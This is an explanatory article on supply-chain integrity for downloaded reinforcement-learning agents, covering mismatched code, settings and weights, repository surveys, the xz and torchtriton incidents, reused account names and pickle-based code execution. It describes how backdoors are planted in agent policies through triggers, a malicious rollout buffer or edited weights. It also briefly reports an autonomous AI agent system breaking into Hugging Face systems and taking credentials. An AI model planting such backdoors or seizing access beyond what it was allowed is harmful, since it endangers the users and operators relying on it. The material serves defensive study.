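# Supply-chain risks for pretrained reinforcement-learning models: when code, configuration files and weights do not match, and how integrity can be checked

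## What a published reinforcement-learning agent consists of

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn a numerical reward. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) lists autonomous vehicles, control of nuclear fusion, cyber defence and drug discovery among the applications of reinforcement learning. Training such a program can take a lot of computing time, so many people download one that is already trained. The download typically combines source code (or a link to it), some configuration files and a file of learned numbers. Whoever runs the program depends on the code, libraries, simulator, data, training run, packaging and download behind those files, which together form its supply chain. The files may not belong together, and an ordinary download contains no proof that they do.

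### Agent, environment and policy

An agent is a program that acts in an environment, often a simulator such as a racing game or a physical model of a hopping leg. At each time step $t$, the agent receives an observation $s_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$. The environment then returns a reward $r_t$ and a new observation. The policy, written $\pi$, is the function that turns observations into actions. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and its weights are the numbers that training adjusts. A checkpoint is a file that stores these weights.

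The total reward that an agent collects in one episode (one race, one game) is its return, and published scores are usually averages of this total. Training algorithms mostly aim at a slightly different quantity, the expected discounted return, which Vyas and colleagues give as the objective. Written out term by term, with $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ for the average over many episodes played with the policy $\pi$, it is

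$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T\big], \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ gives less weight to later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value.

A training run normally starts from random weights. The policy acts for a while, and the algorithm records what happened and changes the weights to make actions with better consequences more probable. This cycle repeats thousands or millions of times. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind many public agents, limits how much a single update can change the policy. The training configuration records the algorithm, the numerical settings, the version of the environment, and the random seed, a number that fixes the sequence of pseudorandom draws.

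In reinforcement learning, the agent usually generates its own training data, because its actions determine which observations it learns from next. The publisher then has no fixed dataset to share for inspection, and a tiny difference early in the run can change everything the policy sees afterwards.

### The files in one repository

Stable-Baselines3 is a widely used library of reinforcement-learning algorithms, and many of its users publish agents on Hugging Face, a public model repository. Gallouédec's *PPO Agent playing CarRacing-v0*, uploaded to the library's official account in February 2023, is a fairly complete example. The agent steers a simulated racing car using images as input. Its publisher trained it with the RL Zoo, a companion framework that provides training scripts and tuned settings.

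The central file is a 10.5 MB zip archive. Stable Baselines3's *On saving and loading* describes the format. Inside the archive, `policy.pth` holds the network's weights; its 3.5 MB correspond to roughly 860,000 weights at four bytes each. A second file, about twice as large, stores the optimiser's internal state, which is needed only to continue training. A file named `data` describes the algorithm's parameters and the shapes of observations and actions, which the library needs to rebuild the agent. It can also contain serialised Python objects, which are one way that loading a model can run code. Two small text files record the software: Stable-Baselines3 1.8.0a4, Python 3.9.12, PyTorch 1.13.1 and Gym 0.21.0. The only hardware information is the line "GPU Enabled: True", without the GPU model.

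Gallouédec also uploaded an unpacked copy of the archive, which visitors can browse. The library's standard download function fetches the zip, so unless the two copies match, a visitor who inspects the unpacked one has not inspected the agent that will run.

The settings are in three text files. `args.yml` lists the options of the training command, including the seed (1260176553). `config.yml` holds the numerical settings. Some of these, such as the batch size of 128, the learning rate and the budget of 4 million steps, affect only training. Other entries specify wrappers, layers of code between environment and agent, which shape every observation the network receives. For this agent, the wrappers shrink each image to 64 by 64 pixels, convert it to greyscale, stack two successive frames and hold each action for two frames of the game. If a user gets the image size wrong, the program will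 probably crash, which reveals the error. If a user holds each action for four frames, everything loads normally, but each action controls the car for twice as long as it did in training. The third file, `env_kwargs.yml`, passes options to the environment. It is empty here, but RL Baselines3 Zoo's *Configuration* gives `gravity: 0.0` as an example of an option it could contain.

Then there is `vec_normalize.pkl`, which is easy to overlook. The racing agent does not need its observation statistics, since its settings turn observation normalisation off. Hugging Face's *PPO Agent playing Hopper-v3*, an agent that controls a one-legged robot, has it on. During training, as Stable Baselines3's *Examples* explains, a wrapper keeps a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of every input feature. The network never sees the raw observation $o$. It sees, in essence,

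$$\hat{o} = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{o - \mu}{\sigma},\, -10,\, 10\right).$$

The library does not save $\mu$ and $\sigma$ in the weights archive. The publisher has to save them separately, and the user has to load them and stop them from updating at test time. Hugging Face's file listing for this agent, *ppo-Hopper-v3*, shows 4.73 kB of statistics beside a 1.7 MB archive. With another run's statistics, or none, the same weights receive different inputs and may well make the robot fall over, without any error message. A check on the weights archive alone therefore covers only part of what determines the agent's actions.

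Most visitors read the model card, a `README.md` file that Hugging Face describes as automatically generated. The racing agent's card lists a mean reward of 174.99 ± 100.17, calculated from ten episodes according to `results.json`. The ± figure is the spread between episodes, so the mean itself is uncertain by about 32 points. The score is marked "verified: false". The hopping robot's score, 2410.11 ± 9.86, is much steadier. Both scores come from the publisher, who can use a single upload function to save the model, evaluate it, write the card and record a video, according to Stable Baselines3's *Integrations*. The video and the training logs are not used at run time.

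None of the racing agent's settings files records which revision of the RL Zoo code ran the training, and the card links to the project's front page, whose contents keep changing. Other repositories hold less. One upload on Hugging Face, an agent for the four-legged Ant-v4 robot, came with the weights archive, a `config.json`, a score and a video, but without separate training-settings files or normalisation statistics. The files in a repository may also date from different times. The history of Hugging Face's *ars-Pendulum-v1* (2022) shows an edit to `args.yml` eight weeks after the first upload, and qgallouedec added a second model file to *a2c-Acrobot-v1-2453577583* more than a year after the original one. Both changes may be innocent, but they mean that two files in the same repository may not come from the same run.

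### Why the weights do not show where they came from

It helps to write training as a function:

$$\theta = T(C, K, E, D, s, H).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $C$ for the source code and its libraries, $K$ for the configuration, $E$ for the environment, $D$ for any data from outside the run (such as human demonstrations or an earlier checkpoint), $s$ for the seed and $H$ for the hardware. For the racing agent, $D$ appears to be empty because the option for an earlier checkpoint is blank.

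A user receives $\theta$ and a partial description of the inputs to $T$. The description is ordinary text, which anyone can edit without changing how the network behaves. The weights are arrays of numbers with no field for their origin. Different inputs can also produce the same $\theta$. A program could even ignore the environment and write the 860,000 numbers to disk. More realistically, someone could train a policy honestly and then alter a few weights by hand, and the arrays would still have the right shape. Some settings, such as the size of the network, can be read from the weights, but there is no general way to recover the inputs from $\theta$.

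The remaining option is to run $T$ again and compare the results. Under SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for supply-chain security, a build is reproducible if repeating it with the same inputs gives bit-for-bit identical output. Training on a GPU can miss that standard even when everyone is honest, because different hardware may add numbers in a different order and round them differently, and the agent's self-generated data can then amplify the difference. A mismatch therefore does not prove that the publisher did anything wrong. A user who tried to retrain the racing agent would also not know which GPU to use.

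### The stages of the supply chain

Vyas and colleagues adapt an early version of the SLSA framework to reinforcement learning. Their pipeline has five stages, and the racing agent fits them easily.

| Stage | What happens | For the racing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A developer obtains code or a pretrained checkpoint from a public site | Stable-Baselines3 and the RL Zoo |
| Components | The developer adds libraries, wrappers and configuration files | PyTorch, Gym, the image wrappers, `config.yml` |
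| Build | A training run produces the weights | 4 million steps of PPO |
| Packaging | The publisher bundles weights and metadata into a versioned file | The zip archive |
| Deployment | A user runs the agent in a simulator or a real system | The user's own machine and copy of the game |

The point of infection is the earliest compromised stage. If a tampered library corrupts the weights during training, the point of infection is when the developer added the library, not the later training run.

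Two entries in SLSA's *Threats and mitigations* describe the problem of mismatched files almost exactly. An adversary can build from source code that differs from the official repository, or can upload a package that the official build process never produced. Either way the public code stays clean, and reviewing it reveals nothing. The remedy in SLSA is provenance, a record of who made an artifact, by what process and from what inputs. Integrity is a narrower property in the sense used here: a file has integrity if it is unchanged since a named party fixed its contents. (SLSA itself uses the word more broadly, for protection against tampering at any stage.)

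Even a perfect record tracing a trained policy back to clean source code gives a user less information than the same record would for a web browser. SLSA advises people to trust code over individuals because code is static and open to analysis, and tracing an ordinary program back to reviewed source is valuable because the source determines what the program does. In a reinforcement-learning project, the source code determines how the policy learns, but what the policy does after training also depends on the environment, the rewards and a long series of chance events.

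### Four separate questions

A backdoor is behaviour hidden in a model that appears only when a particular input or event occurs, and that input or event is its trigger. For agents that observe images, Vyas and colleagues write a triggered observation as

$$\tilde{s} = (1 - m) \circ s + m \circ \Delta,$$

where the mask $m$ is 1 at the pixels the attacker controls and 0 elsewhere, $\Delta$ holds the values the attacker puts there, and $\circ$ multiplies pixel by pixel. A few white pixels in a corner can be enough. A clean model, in what follows, is one without a deliberately planted backdoor.

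Someone who downloads an agent may want to know four things:

1. Is this the file the publisher released?
2. Did the published code and settings produce it?
3. Does it perform as reported?
4. Is it free of a backdoor?

People tend to use "safe" or "verified" to cover all of these questions, even though the answers can differ.

A model file can be authentic even when the settings now published with it are not the ones used to train it. In March 2024 RL Baselines3 Zoo moved its settings for a family of simulated robots to a newer version of the environments, with a warning in the release notes that the pretrained agents still needed updating. Anyone who paired an older checkpoint with the new settings had a genuine file but not the settings that produced it.

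Weights can contain a backdoor even if the published code produced them. Vyas and colleagues built a malicious version of the rollout buffer, the component that stores an agent's recent experience for the next update. Every policy trained with this buffer acquires the backdoor, so a faithful re-run of the training would reproduce it.

An agent can match its reported performance even if its file is not the one the publisher released. An attacker can take a well-known agent, alter its weights and upload the result under a deceptively similar name. In experiments, an altered policy for the Atari game Breakout kept 100% of its normal score, but it chose the attacker's action 99.86% of the time when a trigger appeared on screen.

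Finally, a model can fail to perform as reported even when there has been no attack. For example, the hopping robot can fail this way if its 4.73 kB of normalisation statistics are missing.

### Who has to answer them

The typical user has the weights and an environment to run them in. The example code in Stable Baselines3's *Integrations* shows a fairly typical routine, which is to download the archive, load it, play five episodes and print the mean reward. The code includes a comment that users should make sure they can trust the organisation behind the model, but it doesn't explain how. Vyas and colleagues observe that people test a pretrained model's performance but rarely examine how its architecture is defined, and that they change as little as possible because even small changes can ruin performance.

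This user did not watch the training run and usually cannot repeat it. Timestamps in the racing agent's files suggest that its run took up to about nine hours on a machine with a GPU. Some users could manage a run of that length, but they would still not know the exact code revision or GPU model, and many agents take far longer to train. An attacker needs far fewer resources. Vyas and colleagues estimate that their method of altering finished weights takes minutes on a GPU and needs no training data.

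## Surveys of public repositories: how code, settings and weights come apart

The files in a model repository can stop matching even without an attack, when publishers make sensible changes such as upgrading a library, tidying a settings file, converting weights to another format or swapping in a better checkpoint. Since 2022, several research groups have measured how consistent the files in public repositories are, mostly on Hugging Face and mostly for text or image models. Reinforcement-learning agents have further problems because they depend on an environment that the user installs separately.

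### Ordinary mismatches in agents

An Atari agent can load normally but play badly if the environment version differs from the one it was trained in. In the older `BreakoutNoFrameskip-v4`, the game advances one frame at a time, and the training code usually adds a wrapper that holds each action for four frames. The newer `ALE/Breakout-v5` already holds each action for four frames, so if a user runs an old agent in it and keeps the wrapper, each decision lasts 4 × 4 = 16 frames. At 60 frames a second, an agent that learned to make 15 decisions a second then makes fewer than 4. The newer version also has "sticky actions": at each frame, with probability 0.25, the game repeats the previous action and ignores the new one.

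Some version changes are easier to notice because they cause an error. The four-legged Ant robot supplied 111 numbers per observation in version 3 of its environment and supplies 27 by default in version 4, so a network with 111 inputs stops with an error. A change in the order of the numbers is harder to detect. If a new wrapper lists joint velocities before joint angles, the count is still right, but the network multiplies every velocity by a weight it learned for an angle.

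The training code also changes over time. A settings file often lists only the values that differ from the library's defaults, so when a later release changes a default, the same file describes a different training run. People also edit the settings, as in the 2024 change to RL Baselines3 Zoo. Such edits help people train new agents but mislead them about how the old one was trained.

Publishers also choose which weights to release. Training frameworks commonly save a "best" checkpoint alongside the last one, and a publisher may train with several seeds and upload only the best result. The settings may then list 4 million steps while the weights come from step 2.7 million. Choosing the highest-scoring checkpoint also inflates the published score, even if the publisher reports it honestly. Suppose the publisher of the racing agent had ten equally good checkpoints and tested each for ten episodes.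 Each average would have a standard error of about 32 points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the ten averages would be expected to exceed the true value by about 1.54 standard errors, or roughly 49 points.

Converting weights from 32 bits to 16, or to another library's format, changes the whole file but may barely change what the agent does. A re-upload under the old name, however, can replace the agent with a different one without changing the name or the file size.

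### A worked example with normalisation statistics

A small calculation shows what the wrong normalisation statistics can do to an agent like the hopping robot. Take a single sensor with a raw reading of 12. During training, its readings had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, so the network should receive

$$\hat{o} = \frac{12 - 10}{2} = 1.0.$$

With statistics from some other run, say a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4, it receives

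$$\hat{o} = \frac{12 - 0}{4} = 3.0.$$

Suppose a very simple policy pushes with force $a = 0.5\,\hat{o} - 1$. The force is −0.5 (a push to the left) with the right statistics, but +0.5 (an equally strong push to the right) with the wrong ones.

Under the training statistics, an input of 3.0 corresponds to a raw reading of 16, so the policy responds to 12 as it would have responded to 16. More generally, if training used $\mu$ and $\sigma$ and the user loads $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$, the policy responds to a reading $o$ as if it were

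$$o_{\text{effective}} = \mu + \sigma\,\frac{o - \mu'}{\sigma'} = 10 + \frac{o}{2}.$$

Readings between 8 and 12, which were typical in training, now have the effect of readings between 14 and 16. The policy therefore acts almost all the time on inputs that were rare in training, and a change in the sensor reading has half the effect it should. If the user loads no statistics at all, the network receives a reading of 12 as the raw value 12, an input that only a reading of 34 would have produced in training. A real robot has many inputs, and each can be off by a different amount.

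The weights file has the same hash in all these cases. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that in practice changes if any bit of the file changes.

### Different models under one name, and one model under two

*Discrepancies among Pre-trained Deep Neural Networks* (Montes, Peerapatanapokin and colleagues, 2022) was the first survey to compare collections directly. It covered 36 image-classifier designs that appeared in at least two of four collections: TensorFlow Model Garden, ONNX Model Zoo, Torchvision Models and Keras Applications. The researchers took the accuracy figures that the collections reported, counted the arithmetic operations each network needs, and inspected the source code and diagrams.

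For 12 of 35 designs, the stated accuracy on the standard ImageNet test differed between collections by more than 0.96 percentage points, with a largest gap of 2.62 points. The 152-layer ResNet V1 152 had a stated accuracy of 76.6% in Keras and 78.31% in Torchvision. Torchvision's 101-layer version reached 77.37%, so a user who chose the larger network from Keras would have got a less accurate model.

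The operation counts revealed a labelling error. Torchvision's SqueezeNet 1.0 needed 2.31 times as many operations as the network of the same name in the ONNX collection. ONNX's "1.0" had exactly the same count as its SqueezeNet 1.1, a lighter successor, and Montes and colleagues concluded that the collection had been offering version 1.1 under the older name. Another gap in operation counts came mainly from preprocessing, which is comparable to the wrappers around a reinforcement-learning agent. TensorFlow's ResNet V2 networks take images of 299 by 299 pixels, about 1.8 times as many pixels as the 224 by 224 images in the original design.

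Not all of these differences are defects. Keras's ResNet V2 50 departs from the published design, but it needs fewer operations than the ONNX version and has a slightly higher stated accuracy. Two training runs of the same code can also produce different accuracies without any tampering. The comparison does show that a familiar model name is only a rough guide to the model's design.

The reverse error, in which one set of weights appears under two labels, is harder to spot. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) describes a case in Pythia, a family of language models that researchers use to study how abilities develop during training. Pythia has a standard branch and a "deduped" branch, which was trained on data without repeated documents. For the model with 2.8 billion weights, a widely mirrored revision of the standard branch contained copies of the deduped weights from the same training steps, so anyone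 who used those files to compare the two branches was comparing the deduped model with itself.

The researchers caught this because they hashed the weights of every checkpoint before using it and required all the hashes in a series to differ. File sizes would not have revealed the problem, and the files loaded without errors. The method is not specific to language models and would work just as well for a series of agent checkpoints saved every million steps.

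Loading code can also substitute one model for another. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) reports an example from a test of SOFT, a method for making it harder to tell which texts a language model was trained on. The program saved only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies a larger model. When the evaluation script found no complete model, it loaded the original one without the adapter. Every test then ran on a model that had never been trained on the texts. Attempts to identify the training texts did no better than guessing, which is the same result a successful defence would produce.

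### Stated and measured performance

Montes and colleagues compared published claims, but a comparison cannot show whether the claims are true. Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Artifacts and Security Risks*, tested claims by running the models. They selected 239 models from Hugging Face: 53 for detecting objects, 26 for classifying images and 160 for judging whether a text is positive or negative. Only 148 had a claim that the researchers could check, and 136 of those were text models. Of the 53 object-detection models, 45 had no such claim.

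When a model had a stated accuracy, Jiang and colleagues often failed to reproduce it. Some models missed it by more than 5%, including models from major companies such as Meta. This is fairly direct evidence that a score on a model page can be wrong. The cause is unclear, because a different test set, a different preprocessing step and a false claim can all produce the same gap.

Interviews suggest that practitioners run into this regularly. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) reports interviews with 12 people who work with models from Hugging Face. Nine mentioned differences between claimed and actual performance, and ten mentioned missing information. Two said they had followed a publisher's steps with the same models, datasets and hardware but could not reproduce the published result. The sample was small, and nine of the 12 had paid accounts, so they were probably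 more experienced than the average user.

*Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) tested the 500 most downloaded sentiment models on Hugging Face and reported that about 88% of publishers overstate performance. That figure excludes the models with no stated score, about 60% of the total. Almost none of the publishers had described their test data, so the study used other datasets, such as tweets, product reviews and financial news. A model with an accurately reported score on film reviews may score worse on tweets, just as a racing policy may do worse on a different track from the one its publisher used. The result is therefore good evidence that these models generalise poorly, but weak evidence that the published scores were false.

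The same study also found that annotators could not tell what the output labels meant for 23% of the models. These models returned something like "LABEL_1", and users had to guess whether it meant positive, neutral or negative. Many agents have the same weakness because they output only a number that stands for an action. If one version of a game numbers "left" as 2 and another numbers it as 3, the same output can turn the car the other way.

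### What the documentation leaves out

A user who finds a discrepancy will want to look up how the publisher made the model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found that 67% of the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face had a model card. Models derived from other models had shorter cards than the originals, and those cards relied more on templates and automatically generated text. The racing agent's card was generated automatically, so the existence of a card is weak evidence that someone wrote it with care.

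*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examined 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. It used a tool that turns a repository's public information into a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what a model consists of and where it came from. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, but this overstates how well the repositories are documented, because fields such as the format version were always present. The part that covers training, evaluation and limitations averaged only 19.5%. Training data appeared in 39% of the lists and hyperparameters, the numerical settings of training, in 25%.

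Less popular models seem to be less well documented. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 1.92 million Hugging Face models, regardless of popularity, and found that 7.1% declared their datasets. The two studies used different tools, so 7% and 39% are not exactly comparable, but the gap fits an earlier result. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (Jones, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 18 studies, tested several of their claims on 281,638 model packages, and found a strong correlation between popularity and documentation quality.

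Jones and colleagues also measured how quickly the most popular models change. Over four snapshots, 2,535 different models appeared among Hugging Face's 1,000 most downloaded, compared with 1,127 packages for npm, a long-established JavaScript package registry. A model that drops out of the top thousand may well have fewer users to notice that its files no longer match.

A model can get a low completeness score even when the information exists. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), a survey of 50 people who publish models and 95 who use them, concluded that metadata is often in the wrong place rather than missing. For example, an agent's settings could be in `args.yml`, which a general-purpose tool might not read. A high score also doesn't show that the information is correct, because the scoring tool checks only whether a field has an entry. If someone replaced an agent's settings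 file, its score would stay the same.

Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2025), in *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models*, studied 325 families of language models. They compared the dates of changes on GitHub, where the training code is usually kept, with those on Hugging Face, where users get the weights. The most common pattern, at 39.4%, had little overlap between the two sites and long delays, often with one site inactive while work continued on the other. On average, a change on GitHub had a counterpart on Hugging Face about 16 days later.

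One example from Ajibode and colleagues is an Indonesian language model. Between June and September 2020, its developer changed the base model in the GitHub code, corrected model names and added a training script, but did not update the Hugging Face page. When the developer resumed work on that page, only some of these changes were included. The study measured the timing of updates, not whether the code still matched the weights, so it counts a spelling correction on GitHub as activity even though it does no harm to anyone who downloads the model. Ajibode and colleagues recommend that publishers link every set of weights to a specific revision of the code, which the racing agent's page does not do.

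Weights change more often than users might expect. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) examined 1.28 million file changes in 52,227 language-model repositories. Model files accounted for 41% of these changes, the largest share of any category, and many publishers did not explicitly mark new versions. Two people who download a model a month apart may therefore get different weights under the same name.

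### How many agents the surveys covered

Very few of these results come from agents.

| Study | Sample | Reinforcement-learning agents |
|---|---|---|
| Montes and colleagues | 36 image-classification designs | None |
| Jiang and colleagues | 60,904 Hugging Face models counted, 239 selected for testing | About 1% of those counted, none tested |
| *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* | 12 interviews and 63,182 repositories | Part of the general snapshot, none tested |
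| Jones and colleagues | 281,638 packages | Part of the general dataset, none tested |
| Kadasi and colleagues | 500 sentiment models | None |
| Ajibode and colleagues | 325 language-model families | None |
| Laufer and colleagues | 1.86 million models | Part of the general snapshot, none tested |
| Erfan and colleagues | 2.94 million records, 97,940 examined closely | One of the five largest task groups in the records, none tested |

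Agents have become much more common on Hugging Face over this period. In 2022, the site had roughly 600 agents, which made up one per cent of its models. By 2026, reinforcement learning was among its five largest task groups. Despite this growth, no study in the table ran an agent and compared its return with the published figure.

The general findings probably still apply to the parts of an agent's repository that resemble those of any other, such as the model card, the version history and the stated score, but they may well understate the problem for the rest. A field for training data hardly fits an agent that generates its own data, and users need the environment's version, the wrappers and the normalisation statistics instead. An agent's score also depends on the simulator in which the user runs it, whereas an image classifier has a fixed public test set.

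### A forgotten update or a substituted file

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), an early paper on backdoors in neural networks, examined the Caffe Model Zoo, which was then the most popular source of pretrained models and offered 39 of them. An entry typically had a short text page with a download address and the file's hash, while the weights were usually on another server. A script included with Caffe checked the hash automatically, but anyone who downloaded a file by hand had to remember to check it.

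The hash listed on the page for Network in Network, a popular image model, did not match the file. The page had 49 stars and 24 comments, but none of the comments mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues found in the page's history that the publisher had changed the hash once, but neither version matched the file. They suspected that the publisher had updated the weights again and forgotten to update the page. Another 22 pages listed no hash, so users had nothing to check their downloads against.

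A forgotten update is a plausible explanation, but the hash on the page would also differ from the one the user computes if someone had broken into the server and replaced the file. Downloading the file again can rule out a transmission error. An older copy, if someone has kept one, can show that the file changed, but not who changed it or why. To find out, the user has to ask the publisher, who may not remember or may no longer be reachable.

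The surveys also cannot show how many mismatches were deliberate, because they record files, dates and scores, not people's intentions. Suppose that 5% of honest repositories contain a mismatch, that attackers have replaced the file in 1 repository out of 10,000, and that every replaced file fails the check. Among 10,000 repositories, about 500 honest ones and 1 compromised one would fail, so any given mismatch would have about a 0.2% chance of being an attack. These rates are invented, and the surveys measure neither. But if attacks are much rarer than mistakes, a user who assumes that a mismatch is a mistake will nearly always be right, and an attacker can exploit that habit.

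Jiang and colleagues also point out that a gap between the stated and measured performance scores is a better sign of tampering when the documentation is thorough and accurate, because one more wrong score attracts no attention where wrong scores are common.

A careful attacker would avoid causing a mismatch. The Caffe collection listed its models on a wiki, and Gu and colleagues noted that an attacker could edit it to link to a different page with a backdoored model and the correct hash for that model. The backdoored model would then pass the hash check, even though the honest publisher's file had failed it.

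## Incidents, and code that runs when a model is loaded

Most mismatches between published files are probably mistakes, but investigators have traced some to attackers. The best-documented case involves a compression program rather than a model.

### A release that differed from its public source

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that many Linux systems include. In 2024 its developers published each version as source code in a public repository and as a release archive, which Linux distributions download and build. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported that a build script in the release archives for versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 had a line that was missing from the repository.

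The attacker had put most of the malicious code in the repository, disguised as test files. According to an advisory from the Linux company Red Hat, quoted by TechTarget, these files did nothing unless the script in the release archive triggered their use during the build. Someone who read the repository would have found some unreadable test files, which are ordinary in a compression project. A reviewer had to compare the archive with the repository to find the extra line.

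The finished library interfered with SSH, the standard program for remote login to servers, and Freund thought it probably gave the attacker some form of access. The script changed the build only on 64-bit x86 Linux machines with certain tools, and only when the build was for a Debian or RPM package, the two common package formats on Linux. Anyone who rebuilt the library by hand would therefore have got a clean copy, and Freund suspected that the packaging condition was meant to hinder investigators.

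Freund found the backdoor by chance. He noticed that SSH logins on a test version of Debian used a surprising amount of processor time, and that a failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. The first affected version had been released about five weeks earlier. The backdoor had mostly reached pre-release versions of Linux distributions, so the damage was probably small.

Larhzu (2024), the project's original maintainer, states that a second maintainer, known as Jia Tan, created and signed both archives. Freund considered a hijacked account unlikely because the same person had discussed supposed fixes for the resulting errors on mailing lists. The signatures were therefore genuine, and checking them would have correctly shown that the releases came from someone authorized to make them. Larhzu published clean versions on 29 May 2024.

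### A library under a familiar name

PyTorch, the library used for the racing agent's neural network, also had an incident in December 2022. Its nightly builds, experimental versions published every day, depended on a package called torchtriton that PyTorch distributed from its own index. Someone uploaded a different package with the same name to PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. The installation program pip gave PyPI precedence, so users automatically received that package instead of PyTorch's.

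The package collected system information, SSH keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory, and sent them to an outside server. According to PyTorch, it reached people who installed a nightly build on Linux through pip between 25 and 30 December. The malicious program ran only if their code imported the package, which PyTorch did not do by default. PyTorch learned of the problem on 30 December, renamed the dependency and registered a harmless placeholder on PyPI. The security company Wiz (2022) reports that the uploader denied malicious intent and said they had deleted the data.

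The racing agent's files list PyTorch 1.13.1, a stable release, and the incident did not affect stable releases. A user can work this out only because the publisher recorded the version. The incident resulted in stolen data, but a library that runs during training usually has the same permissions as the training program, so it could also have changed the weights.

Vyas and colleagues cite both incidents as precedents for their malicious rollout buffer. Their third precedent is AIJacking, an attack that exploits renamed Hugging Face accounts.

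### Account names that change hands

A model's address on Hugging Face combines an account name and a model name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) demonstrated that if the owner deletes the account, anyone can register its name again. The new owner can then upload a different model under the old address, and every program that downloads the model by name will fetch the new one.

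If an account is deleted without transferring its models, downloads fail until someone else registers the name, so users have a chance to notice. A replaced model is much harder to notice if the original owner first transferred the model to another account, for example after a merger. Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so existing programs keep working. If the old account is later deleted, a stranger can register its name and recreate the model's address. The redirect then stops, and the same code downloads the stranger's model without interruption.

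Saraf and Balassiano tested the method on two cloud services that offered models from Hugging Face, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They registered abandoned account names, uploaded models that opened a connection to their own server, and deployed them. Both times they gained access to the environment running the model, although on Google's service this was a container with limited scope. This was a demonstration, and they removed the malicious code afterwards, but they also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim.

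After Saraf and Balassiano's report in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose owners no longer exist, and it blocks their deployment. In September 2025, Saraf and Balassiano still considered the underlying risk unsolved. They recommend requesting a specific revision of a model instead of the latest one. A revision's identifier depends on its contents and history, so a stranger who recreates the address cannot in practice supply different files under the same identifier. The download call in Stable Baselines3's documentation takes only a repository name and a file name, so the user gets the latest revision.

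An attacker who broke into Hugging Face itself would not need an abandoned name. In July 2026 the company reported that an autonomous AI agent system had gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models. Alger (2026) quotes the company at greater length, including its statement that it had verified its own software packages and container images as clean. The assurance about the packages is stronger because a company knows what its own packages should contain, which is much harder to establish for millions of models uploaded by other people.

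### Why a model file can be a program

Python programs often save objects with the pickle module, and PyTorch has long used it for weights. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that a pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding an object. Most instructions place a number or a piece of text on a stack, a temporary list of values. The `GLOBAL` instruction fetches a function or class from a Python library, and `REDUCE` calls it with values from the stack.

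In a harmless file, the function might arrange a list of numbers into a table. But whoever writes the file chooses the function, and Python has built-in functions that run any text as a program. A malicious file can run the attacker's code first and then return the correct weights, so the user sees an agent that loads and plays normally.

In the Stable-Baselines3 format, such instructions can be in `policy.pth`, the `data` file or `vec_normalize.pkl`, a separate file of normalisation statistics that is also a pickle.

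### The 2024 code review and later fixes

*How to Make Hugging Face to Hug Worms*, which Zhou presented at the Black Hat Asia security conference in 2024, reviews 33 libraries that work with Hugging Face. Zhou counted the places where they load pickles, judged which were unsafe, and checked whether an attacker could exploit them when a user follows the official instructions. Zhou reported 58 unsafe calls in 15 libraries, six of them exploitable in this way. However, Zhou's list shows the 58 calls in only 12 libraries, because the other three load pickles but make no unsafe calls.

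Five of the 15 are reinforcement-learning libraries:

| Library and version | Pickle-loading calls | Unsafe | Exploitable through official usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-Baselines3 2.1.0 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| mbrl-lib 0.2.0 (Meta) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| RL Baselines3 Zoo 2.1.0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| ML-Agents (Unity) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sample Factory 2.1.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

These reinforcement-learning libraries contained 6 of the 58 unsafe calls and 2 of the 6 exploitable ones. These numbers are too small to conclude that reinforcement-learning software is worse than the rest, but the standard way of downloading an agent was vulnerable.

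Zhou hid code in a Stable-Baselines3 agent for a moon-landing game and loaded the agent using the commands that Hugging Face recommended. The code only created an empty file, to prove that it had run. Hugging Face's scanner gave no warning, because the pickle was stored as encoded text inside the archive's `data` file. Zhou also showed that such code could upload infected copies to the victim's account and spread from there to other users.

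Hugging Face fixed two of the flaws in transformers, its main library for language models, in version 4.36. Both have public vulnerability numbers. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch has by default loaded weights in a restricted mode that accepts only approved types of object. This protects users when they load a file like `policy.pth` with PyTorch, but not when another part of the program opens a pickle without it.

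To download an agent from Hugging Face, Stable-Baselines3 users must now consent to pickle loading by setting `TRUST_REMOTE_CODE` to `True`. The project gives its own organisation as an example of a trusted source. The option warns users but does not inspect the file, so a malicious pickle can still run once the option is on. Even the project's official agents require it, so people who use agents regularly will probably get used to switching it on. The Python example in the documentation sets it for the whole program, including any later downloads. The command-line example is safer in this respect because it sets the option for a single command.

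### What scanners and safetensors cover

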